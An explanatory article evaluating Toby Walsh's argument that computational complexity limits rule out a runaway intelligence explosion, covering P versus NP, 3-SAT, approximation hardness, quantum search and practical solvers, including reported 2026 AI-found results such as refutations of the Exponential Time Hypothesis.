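# The computational complexity argument against a technological singularity

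## What Walsh argued and what computational complexity measures

The computational complexity argument against a technological singularity is the objection that some problems will remain out of reach however much computing performance grows, because they need too much computation or because no algorithm can solve them. The AI researcher Toby Walsh made it in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), as the last of six reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will undergo runaway exponential growth.

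The idea Walsh argued against goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" for this event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" to follow.

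More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, warned in September 2026 that AI systems able to automate AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and produce years of progress in months or less, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. The blogger jefftk (2026) notes in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027.

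People also use the word more loosely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that we are already "in the singularity". The experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed, because AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Walsh's definition is close to theirs. He defines the singularity as the point when we build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding ours by orders of magnitude. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design, then uses the improved design to improve it again. Walsh named this mechanism in the summary he added when *AI Magazine* published the article in 2017.

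### What Walsh does not deny

Walsh expects machines to overtake us. In 2016 he predicted superhuman intelligence, meaning ability above that of the best humans, in 30 or 40 years, and said that many of his colleagues in AI thought the same. He disputes the idea that machine intelligence will grow exponentially in a runaway. Without a runaway, he wrote, we might still get superhuman machines, but we might have to program much of them painfully ourselves. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reads him the same way in his reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* (2025), Walsh thought it reasonable to suppose that AI will match and likely exceed human intelligence within our children's lifetime, perhaps within our own.

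Whether Walsh counts as a sceptic therefore depends on how the singularity is defined. Vinge describes its essence as superhumanity in one place and as the intellectual runaway in another. Walsh is a sceptic only under the second definition, since under the first he was forecasting a singularity for around the middle of the century.

Walsh begins with two mathematical quibbles. He points out that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one. The function 1/(1−t) has a true singularity at t = 1: it equals 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and it has no value at t = 1. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The function 2ᵗ grows exponentially, but it equals only 2 at t = 1 and stays finite at every later time. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind agree that only hyperbolic growth leads to a true singularity. Exponential growth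 has a constant growth rate, while in hyperbolic growth the rate rises with the quantity. They think recursive self-improvement could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, although in finite systems friction usually slows growth into an S-curve well before a singularity. Walsh treats exponential growth as the threshold for a technological singularity, so his denial also covers hyperbolic growth, which is faster.

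His other quibble is that whether growth is exponential depends on the scale. A machine whose score goes 1, 2, 4, 8 from year to year is growing exponentially, but on a base-2 logarithmic scale the same machine scores 0, 1, 2, 3, which is linear growth. Walsh leaves open how to measure intelligence. He assumes that some appropriate and reasonable scale exists, and that a singularity means exponential growth on that scale.

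### How the cost of a problem grows

Computational complexity is the study of how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, n. Running time is counted in elementary steps, so it does not depend on the speed of a particular computer. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity*, Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that the difficulty of computing a function is an intrinsic property of the function. This is why the subject is relevant to machines that nobody has built yet.

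The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps (Aaronson 2011, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*). This is polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of n. In exponential time, it grows like a constant raised to the power n, as when a program searches through all 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones. The course notes *Complexity* compare n² seconds with 2ⁿ seconds. At n = 5, these are 25 and 32 seconds. At n = 50, they are 2,500 seconds (about 42 minutes) and about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ seconds (some 36 million years).

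Theorists use "polynomial" as a rough stand-in for "practical". Aaronson concedes that an algorithm with 1.00000001ⁿ steps would run much faster in practice than one with n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. He defends the convention by arguing that the two ideas have matched so often in experience that theorists became comfortable equating them.

Most results in the field concern the worst case, the hardest input of a given size. For example, the fastest method Aaronson knew of for finding a factor of an n-digit number needs roughly 2 raised to the cube root of n steps. That figure describes hard inputs, such as the product of two large primes, whereas a factor of an even number can be found at once.

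P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Finding the shortest path between two points in a network is one example, and Bruda (2024), in *Introduction to Complexity Theory*, lists sorting as another. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Sudoku, generalized to grids of any size, is in NP because a computer can check a completed grid quickly, even if finding the solution took a long time. Everything in P is also in NP. No one has proved whether the two classes are the same, though nearly all complexity theorists assume they differ.

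The standard hard problem in NP is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of conditions, each joining three variables or their negations by "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. For example:

- A or B or not C
- not A or C or D
- not B or not C or not D

Setting A and C to true and B to false satisfies all three, whatever D is. With four variables there are only 16 combinations to try, but with 100 there are more than 10³⁰. Every problem in NP, including Sudoku, translates into 3-SAT in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. This makes 3-SAT NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) states that if P and NP differ, we cannot expect an efficient solution to any NP-hard problem.

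A problem is intractable if an algorithm can solve it in principle but no polynomial-time method works for all inputs. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve it for all inputs in any amount of time. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. A program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a general test for halting would settle that conjecture and every other one of the same form. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such test exists. Aaronson uses mathematical proofs to illustrate the two kinds of difficulty. It is undecidable whether a statement has a proof at all, but a computer can determine whether it has a proof of at most n symbols by trying all 2ⁿ candidates. At n = 1,000, the universe would decay into black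 holes and radiation before the search ended.

In practice, people use heuristics, methods that often work well but are not guaranteed to be fast or to find the best answer on every input. For example, finding the shortest round trip through n cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is NP-hard. One heuristic is to always go to the nearest unvisited city, which is quick and often gives a decent tour, but sometimes a bad one.

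Other methods guarantee a certain fraction of the best possible value on every input. This fraction is their approximation ratio. For 3-SAT, the goal can be to satisfy as many conditions as possible. A condition on three different variables fails for only one of the eight ways of setting them, so random values satisfy seven eighths of the conditions on average. A simple procedure finds values that always satisfy at least that many, which guarantees a ratio of 7/8.

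### What a faster machine buys

The table shows the largest input a machine can process in 10¹⁸ steps, roughly the number the largest supercomputers perform in a second. It also shows the largest input a machine a million times faster can process in the same time.

| Steps the method needs | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps | Largest n with 10²⁴ steps |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 10⁹ | 10¹² |
| 2ⁿ | 59 | 79 |
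| n! | 19 | 24 |
| 2 to the power 2ⁿ | 5 | 6 |

Walsh quotes a doubling time of two years for the number of transistors on a chip. If speed doubles at that rate, a millionfold increase takes twenty doublings, or 40 years. Over that time, the largest n that the 2ⁿ method can handle rises by 20, one for each doubling. For the n! method it rises by 5, and each further increase takes longer than the last. Going from 24 to 25 requires a machine 25 times as fast, which takes more than nine years. For the method in the bottom row, going from 6 to 7 takes 128 years.

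Still, the solvable size keeps growing in every row for as long as the speed does. Walsh calls exponential growth in performance "inadequate" to run super-exponential algorithms, those whose running time grows faster than any cⁿ, like those in the last two rows. "Inadequate" must therefore mean that the solvable size grows slowly.

Compute has recently grown faster than doubling every two years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, rises about tenfold a year. At that rate it grows a millionfold in six years. But part of the gain comes from better AI algorithms, which would not speed up a fixed 2ⁿ search. Hardware and spending alone provide about fourfold growth a year, so a millionfold increase, which adds about 20 to the n such a search can handle, would take ten years.

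Walsh's quibble about scale also matters. If a machine's speed doubles every two years and its ability is measured by the largest n it can handle with the n² method, its ability grows exponentially, doubling every four years. Measured by the largest n it can handle with the 2ⁿ method, its ability grows only linearly.

### The argument in steps

Walsh's argument from complexity takes up one short paragraph, and the wording is the same in the 2016 and 2017 versions. It has six steps:

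1. AI systems run on computers that obey the traditional models of computation.
2. Exponential growth in the performance of such computers is inadequate to run super-exponential algorithms.
3. No amount of growth in performance makes an undecidable problem decidable.
4. Much of complexity theory is about the worst case, and much of AI uses heuristics to solve, in practice, problems that are intractable in the worst case.
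5. There are fundamental limits to the quality of these heuristics too.
6. So there will be classes of problems that even a superhuman intelligence cannot solve well, even approximately.

Step 2 covers less than it may seem to, because most of the famous hard problems, including 3-SAT, do not need super-exponential time. For those problems, the 2ⁿ row of the table is the worst case that applies.

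Steps 2 and 3 are also about growth in performance, and a more intelligent machine could find a better method instead of just running the old one faster. Trying every order of cities in the travelling salesman problem takes about n! steps, which allows 19 cities on the original machine and 24 on one a million times faster, a speedup that would take about 40 years of doubling every two years. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps, which allows the original machine to handle 48 cities.

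To show further that a problem stays out of reach *however smart* the machine is, one needs a theorem about all algorithms, including undiscovered ones. Turing proved such a theorem for the halting problem. For NP-hard problems, the claim depends on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ, and even this would rule out only methods that run in polynomial time on every input. Yampolskiy overlooks this in a passage he quotes from his own earlier work. He infers from the assumption that better solutions to such problems will come from more hardware and not from higher intelligence. Held and Karp's method is a counterexample, and it would remain one even if somebody proved that P and NP differ.

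Even if all six steps are sound, they establish only that some problems will defeat even a superhuman intelligence. Walsh's paragraph does not connect this to his thesis that intelligence will not grow exponentially. Yampolskiy makes this objection briefly in his reply. He agrees that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but argues that superintelligence does not require solving them and that solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty. The halting problem is as undecidable for people as it is for mice, yet people are more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues, who list complexity and the halting problem among the fundamental limits on superintelligence, add that such limits do not make it easy to predict concrete capabilities such as "curing" ageing.

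Applying computational complexity to a singularity requires a premise about how much computation self-improvement takes. In a simple model, an AI system doubles its speed with every generation, and designing generation k + 1 means solving a problem of size k. Generation k runs 2ᵏ steps per unit of time. If the design problem takes 2ᵏ steps, each generation lasts one unit of time, and the system's speed runs away exponentially even though every redesign requires solving an exponentially hard problem. If the problem takes only k² steps, the generations get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into six units of time, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. The generations keep getting longer, and growth falls below exponential, only if the number of steps grows faster than 2ᵏ. At 3ᵏ steps, the tenth redesign takes about 58 units of time, and at k! steps it takes more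 than 3,500.

So the argument works only if the computation required for each redesign grows faster than the speed of the system carrying it out, on the instances that actually come up. Walsh gives no evidence for this in his paragraph on complexity. He comes closest in a separate objection about diminishing returns, where he suggests that the obstacles to greater intelligence may get harder faster than the systems improve.

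## Which limits on computation are proved and which are assumed

Mathematicians have proved limits that hold for every possible algorithm for undecidable problems and for some problems that need exponential time. For most hard problems that come up in practice, they only assume such limits, and in October 2026 AI systems proved several of the field's standard assumptions false.

### Limits with a proof

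Rice's theorem (1953) extends undecidability from the halting problem to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every rewritten program, whether it still gives the same answers as the original. Such a test would be useful to a self-improving system. But the theorem is about arbitrary programs, and a designer can choose to write programs it can check. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), notes that people knew how most well-designed programs worked, whereas with neural networks they can mostly just observe inputs and outputs. Even for a network, the obstacle is usually time, not undecidability. If a network reads 1,000 bits and always stops, a computer could in principle test all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

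The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, implies that some problems need exponential time. One is predicting whether a program of length n, run on its own text, will output "yes" within 2ⁿ steps. Running the program answers the question in roughly 2ⁿ steps, and no predictor can be much faster, however intelligent its designer. If a much faster predictor existed, someone could write a program D that applies it to whatever text D receives and outputs the opposite of the prediction. D would finish within 2ⁿ steps because the predictor is fast. Run on its own text, D would output "yes" exactly when the predictor's answer was "no", so the predictor would be wrong about D.

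This problem is artificial, but researchers have also found natural ones. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that it takes exponential time to decide who wins from a given position in chess, generalized to n by n boards. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin had proved a stronger limit for deciding whether a statement about whole numbers is true when it uses addition but no multiplication. Every method needs doubly exponential time on the hardest cases, or 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps, where n is the length of the statement and c is a constant. So some problems do require the super-exponential algorithms in Walsh's argument.

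Computers have long played ordinary chess better than any person, even though they have no fast method for deciding every position on boards of every size.

### The assumption that P differs from NP

No such proof exists for 3-SAT, or for the thousands of other NP-hard problems in fields such as scheduling, routing and circuit design. The claim that they are hard rests on the assumption that P and NP differ. Most computer scientists believe this, but the question was still open in late November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). Basu and Sabin add that a proof that P equals NP might not provide a method fast enough to use. When Walsh wrote his article, nobody had even proved that 3-SAT needs more than n² steps on an ordinary computer.

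In a note from about 2024, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch gave two reasons to believe that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. He published the note in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The first reason is that many people have looked for such an algorithm and failed. The second, which Gasarch found more compelling, is that the algorithm would also solve every other problem in NP. For three more specific assumptions about running times, he could cite only failed attempts and his own opinion. All three turned out to be false in October 2026.

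Walsh's claim is about machines smarter than people, so people's failed attempts are weak evidence for it.

### How AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Intelligence cannot change how much computation a problem requires, but it can reveal that people overestimated the requirement. Matrix multiplication, the main operation in running neural networks, is an example. The school method for multiplying two n by n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and later researchers lowered it to about 2.37. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's AI lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026. In November the AI proved that no method can have a lower exponent, so even a more intelligent system cannot improve on it (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*).

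Trying every combination of values for the n variables in a 3-SAT problem takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1985 Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer lowered the base from 2 to about 1.618 (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*), and by 2019 others had lowered it to about 1.307. Ignoring smaller factors, 10¹⁸ steps are enough for 59 variables at base 2, 86 at base 1.618 and 154 at base 1.307. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the base cannot be lowered past some limit above 1. Under this conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is a constant c greater than 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps.

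Anthropic and OpenAI both published refutations in late October 2026. Each gave an algorithm that runs in 2^o(n) steps, which is fewer than c^n for any fixed c above 1 once n is large enough. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens (very roughly a hundred books' worth of text) and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's model reached its result independently. Both companies supplied computer-checked proofs.

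The improvement grows extremely slowly with input size. In OpenAI's algorithm the exponent is proportional to n × log log n / √(log n), as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). With logarithms to base 2 and constants left out, the factor multiplying n is about 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.13 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) explains why Anthropic's version also improves slowly. Each level of the algorithm squares the number of nodes in a graph but reduces the exponent by only a constant factor, so each further reduction requires an input size with about twice as many digits.

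Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). That threshold has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. *Lowered crossover points* estimates that no algorithm with the general design of Anthropic's, however well engineered, gains on 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. So the refutation does not change which 3-SAT problems anyone can solve today.

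It also applies to fewer problems than one might expect. Translating another problem into 3-SAT often adds variables, and the new algorithm saves so little that a modest increase cancels the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution must be a connected piece of a network. The natural way to describe connectedness takes about n log n variables instead of n, which is enough to cancel the gain. Fortnow adds that the algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem. But some problems do get subexponential algorithms, such as finding the largest set of points in a network with no links between them.

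Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that researchers had used ETH to derive hundreds, perhaps thousands, of other results about how hard problems are. Those results have lost their support, though some may still be true. They propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990, and prove that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm for 3-SAT has a running time whose exponent grows like a power of n below 1, such as √n or n to the power 0.99.

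The table shows how much the limits on computation depend on the remaining assumptions. It gives the largest number of variables a 3-SAT algorithm could handle at each running time, ignoring constant factors.

| Steps needed | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps | Largest n with 10²⁴ steps | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.307ⁿ | 154 | 206 | Algorithm exists |
| 2 to the power √n | 3,575 | 6,356 | Impossible if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true |
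| n³ | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Impossible if P and NP differ |

A proof that P and NP differ would exclude only the last row. The middle row would remain possible, and under it a computer could solve hard inputs more than twenty times larger than under the first row. Walsh's argument depends on how quickly the computation needed to solve a problem grows, and such a proof would leave much of that undetermined.

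The other two assumptions on Gasarch's list concern problems that computers can already solve in polynomial time. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given whole numbers add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and researchers had conjectured that no algorithm could lower that exponent, or the exponent of 3 for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. An Anthropic model lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote up the proofs in October 2026. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save less than 2% of the steps even if the new method had no extra overhead. Gasarch suggests 1.5 as the next conjectured minimum for the 3SUM exponent, at least until AI lowers it further.

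The practical gain is negligible in all of these cases. But the cases undermine one argument for Walsh's conclusion, namely that if experts have long failed to find a faster way to solve a problem, a smarter machine would fail too.

### Limits on approximation

Walsh's claim that heuristics have fundamental limits is better supported. For 3-SAT with three distinct variables per condition, a simple procedure always satisfies at least 7/8 of the conditions. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any higher fixed fraction is NP-hard, even when some choice of values satisfies every condition.

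The proof uses a polynomial-time translation from any 3-SAT list to a new one. If the whole original list can be satisfied, so can the whole new list. If not, at most slightly over 7/8 of the new conditions can be satisfied together. If a polynomial-time method always satisfied at least 90% of the conditions in a satisfiable list, running it on the new list would show which case holds and so solve the original 3-SAT problem. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can offer that guarantee, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

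A similar limit applies to Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In the mid-1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method that guarantees about 0.878 of the largest possible number of links. It places the points on a high-dimensional sphere so that linked points tend to lie far apart, then cuts the sphere in half with a random plane through the centre. If two linked points are at an angle θ (in radians), the plane separates them with probability θ/π. Each link counts as (1 − cos θ)/2 in the placement step, and these values add up to at least that largest number. The ratio of the probability to the count is lowest at about 134 degrees, where it is 0.742/0.845, or 0.878.

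For three decades nobody found a polynomial-time method with a better guarantee. Håstad's work showed only that going above 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard. To close the gap, theorists relied on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each condition links two variables, and the value of one determines the value the other must take. If some choice of values satisfies every condition, it is easy to find by guessing one value and following the links. Khot conjectured that when almost all, but not all, of the conditions can hold at once, it is NP-hard even to tell the case apart from one in which hardly any can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the problem as hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation. Khot and others later showed that, if the conjecture is true, beating 0.878 for Max-Cut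 is NP-hard.

OpenAI released an AI proof of the unique games conjecture on 6 October 2026. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that OpenAI also proved the Max-Cut result directly, without using unique games. The Max-Cut limit therefore depends only on P differing from NP. AI research in the same few weeks removed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and strengthened Walsh's claim about heuristics.

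The limits are much more restrictive for some problems than for others. Walsh's phrase about failing to solve a problem "well, even approximately" hardly fits a guarantee of 88% of the best cut. For the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, polynomial-time methods can get within 1% of the best value, or within any other fixed percentage. The phrase fits the clique problem much better, which is to find the largest group in a network whose members are all linked to one another. In a large network of n members, it is NP-hard even to tell whether the largest such group has about n^(5/6) members or only n^(1/6). For a network of a million people, those sizes are 100,000 and 10.

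These theorems all concern what polynomial-time methods can guarantee on the worst inputs. They don't rule out slower methods. For example, the subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT can be adapted to find the exact maximum number of conditions that any choice of values can satisfy, although it again saves time only on absurdly large inputs.

A proof that P and NP differ would make the limits on approximation unconditional. In November 2026 AI systems settled a related question that researchers had treated as an easier preliminary problem since the late 1970s. It compares two numbers computed from an n by n table, the permanent and the determinant. To compute the permanent, one takes every way to pick n entries with exactly one in each row and column, multiplies the entries in each pick, and adds up the products. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. For a table with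 rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. Computing the determinant takes polynomially many additions and multiplications, whereas the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ. Leslie Valiant conjectured that no polynomial-size formula or circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, which researchers write as VP ≠ VNP.

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI both released on 23 November. The proofs show that the number of operations must grow faster than any polynomial, but not whether it must grow exponentially. They do not settle P versus NP, because a general computer can do more than add and multiply. For example, it can inspect individual digits.

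Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then rose to 96% after the new proofs. On 25 November he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far", mainly because of the lower bound for matrix multiplication, which he had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. This is one expert's hunch, but he has seen several comparable problems solved within two months.

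### Quantum computers and hypercomputation

Walsh limits his argument to computers that obey "our traditional models of computation". Yampolskiy replies that other kinds of machine, such as quantum computers and hypercomputers, avoid most of the limits.

Quantum computers can search faster than ordinary ones, but the time needed still grows exponentially if all they do is test candidates. A quantum computer can hold all 2ⁿ candidate solutions in superposition, but reading out the result gives only one of them, at random, so an algorithm must first make the correct one more likely. In Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm, the correct candidate starts with an amplitude of 1/√(2ⁿ), and the probability of reading it out is the square of its amplitude. Each step adds about twice the starting amplitude, so the search takes around √(2ⁿ) steps. With 10¹⁸ steps, a quantum computer could search 2¹¹⁹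 candidates, while an ordinary computer could search 2⁵⁹. Making both machines a million times faster would add 40 to the quantum computer's exponent and 20 to the ordinary computer's. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm that only tests candidates can do fundamentally better than Grover's.

A quantum algorithm that exploits a problem's structure can do far better. Peter Shor's algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Now It Can Be Told* that an AI has found a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its running time is only slightly above polynomial, but it is still too slow to use in practice. Cryptographers had expected these problems to resist quantum computers, so AI has overturned another hardness assumption. But nobody has shown that factoring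 or these lattice problems are NP-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists either, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ.

The firmest limits also apply to quantum computers. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer with at most an exponential slowdown, so quantum computers cannot decide any undecidable problem. They also cannot decide Fischer and Rabin's statements about addition in polynomial time. If they could, an ordinary computer could decide those statements in exponential time by simulating them, which Fischer and Rabin proved is impossible.

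Hypercomputation would go further, using hypothetical devices to compute things that no ordinary computer can, however long it runs. One design performs its first step in half a second, its second in a quarter and so on, completing infinitely many steps in one second. It could solve the halting problem by running a program for one second and checking whether it had stopped. No one knows how to build such a device. Its 144th step would have to take less than the Planck time of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, below which current physical theories no longer apply. Yampolskiy himself describes hypercomputers as "perhaps, not yet discovered", and in the same reply he quotes his earlier view that no future hardware will overcome the physical limits on the speed and energy use of computation.

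## Why problems that are hard in the worst case are often solved in practice

A limit on the worst case holds an AI system back only if the problems it has to solve resemble the worst case. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen sets out the reasoning that would lead from hard problems to weak machines, filling the gaps in arguments by the writers Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold. It has eight steps:

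1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the input is small.
3. So the best agent solves inputs only slightly larger than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger inputs brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent has only small long-term consequences.
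7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together do too.
8. So the arrival of AI has only small long-term consequences.

Branwen grants that the conclusion follows, but considers each of the first five steps questionable or false. The conclusion is also stronger than Walsh's position, because Walsh expects superhuman machines. Refuting the argument therefore does not refute his thesis about growth.

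The case against step 3 is the weakest. Branwen argues that better code and specialised hardware can speed up a method by orders of magnitude, enough to handle inputs two or even ten times as large. A hundredfold speedup does multiply the feasible input size n by ten if the method takes n² steps, but it adds less than 7 to n if the method searches through 2ⁿ combinations.

The objections to steps 4 and 5 do not depend on complexity. A shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of waste from its routes gains a lot, because its profit margin is only a few per cent of revenue. Small advantages also accumulate. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, peaked at 2,882. Under the rating formula, Komodo would score 94% of the points against Carlsen on average. Ignoring draws, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.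 As for step 7, people can copy an AI system onto as much hardware as they have, so the number of AIs could matter even if each were no better than a person.

That leaves step 1, which experience with real problems can test.

### Ways round the worst case

Most programs for 3-SAT and similar problems, known as SAT solvers, guess values and learn from contradictions. Suppose a list contains these conditions:

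- not A or B
- not A or not B or C
- not B or not C

If the solver guesses that A is true, B must be true, and then C must be too, which violates the last condition. The solver traces the contradiction back to its guess and records that A is false. With 100 variables, those few steps eliminate 2⁹⁹ combinations. On the worst inputs, the solver finds contradictions only after many guesses, and each one eliminates few combinations. But when the conditions describe a machine or a delivery schedule, a few choices often determine many others.

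Some very large planning problems can be solved in practice. A program represents each possible action at each time step as a true-or-false variable, and adds conditions such as "a truck can unload only what it carries". Branwen cites a 2012 result by Jussi Rintanen, whose planner solved a satellite-directing problem with 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million conditions without taking back a single guess. Trying every combination of just 59 variables would take nearly 10¹⁸ steps.

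The best solvers still fail on other inputs. The rules in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* call for 300 to 600 test problems. According to KIT (2026), the German university whose team won the parallel and cloud tracks, the winner of the 2026 main track solved 276 problems, with up to 5,000 seconds for each. KIT's cloud solver solved 301, using 800 processor cores for up to 200 seconds per problem. If the tracks used the same problems, the cloud solver solved only 9% more of them with 32 times as much processor time, which is the kind of small gain we would expect if Walsh's argument is right.

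Held and Karp's method can solve the travelling salesman problem for up to 48 cities in 10¹⁸ steps. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found a tour of 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest, using about 136 years of processor time. In 2025 Cook and others found and proved the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. The methods used for these two tours take exponential time on some inputs, but they did not on these two.

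For larger maps, people settle for an approximation. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. They could establish this without knowing the shortest tour by calculating a lower bound on its length. A simple bound comes from the fact that every tour joins each place to two others, so no tour can be shorter than half the sum of every place's distances to its two nearest neighbours. More elaborate bounds come much closer to the true minimum, and the gap between the bound and the tour is the most by which the tour could be shortened. The proved limits on approximation concern guarantees made in advance for all maps, so they do not rule out a guarantee for one map obtained after the computation has finished.

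Restricting a problem to a special case can also make it easier. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the cheapest tour of a set of cities. If the travel costs between cities can be any numbers, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within a fixed multiple of the cheapest unless P equals NP. For points on a flat map, with costs given by straight-line distances, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell found polynomial-time methods in the 1990s that get within any chosen percentage of the cheapest tour.

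Randomness can speed up even the worst case. In 1999 Uwe Schöning published a method for 3-SAT that starts with random values, picks a condition they violate, flips one of its three variables at random and repeats, starting over with new random values after a while. In any solution, at least one of those three variables has the opposite value, so each flip has at least a one-in-three chance of bringing the values closer to that solution. The method needs about 1.334ⁿ steps for n variables, so 10¹⁸ steps are enough for about 144 variables. It has a small chance of missing a solution that exists, but more repetitions can make that chance as small as desired.

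Branwen considers changing the problem one of the most useful ways to get around a hard problem. For example, a warehouse robot may navigate worse than a person, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always read its location from them.

### Where the hard inputs are

Typical inputs can be hard. Suppose someone writes a 3-SAT list by repeatedly picking three variables at random and negating each with probability one half. The difficulty depends mainly on the number of conditions per variable. With two or three, so many combinations work that a solver soon finds one. With many more than four, contradictions appear after fewer guesses, so the solver can prove sooner that no combination works. The search takes longest at about 4.27, where long lists switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. Solutions there are rare, and a wrong guess often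 leads to a contradiction only after many more guesses.

A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of where the switch happens. Each condition rules out one eighth of all combinations, so with n variables and r conditions per variable, an average of 2ⁿ × (7/8)ʳⁿ combinations satisfy the whole list. When r exceeds about 5.19, this average shrinks towards zero as n grows, so almost no long list has a solution. The real switch comes earlier because a few lists with enormous numbers of solutions account for most of the average. At 4.27 conditions per variable and 100 variables, the average is still about 200,000, but many lists have no solution.

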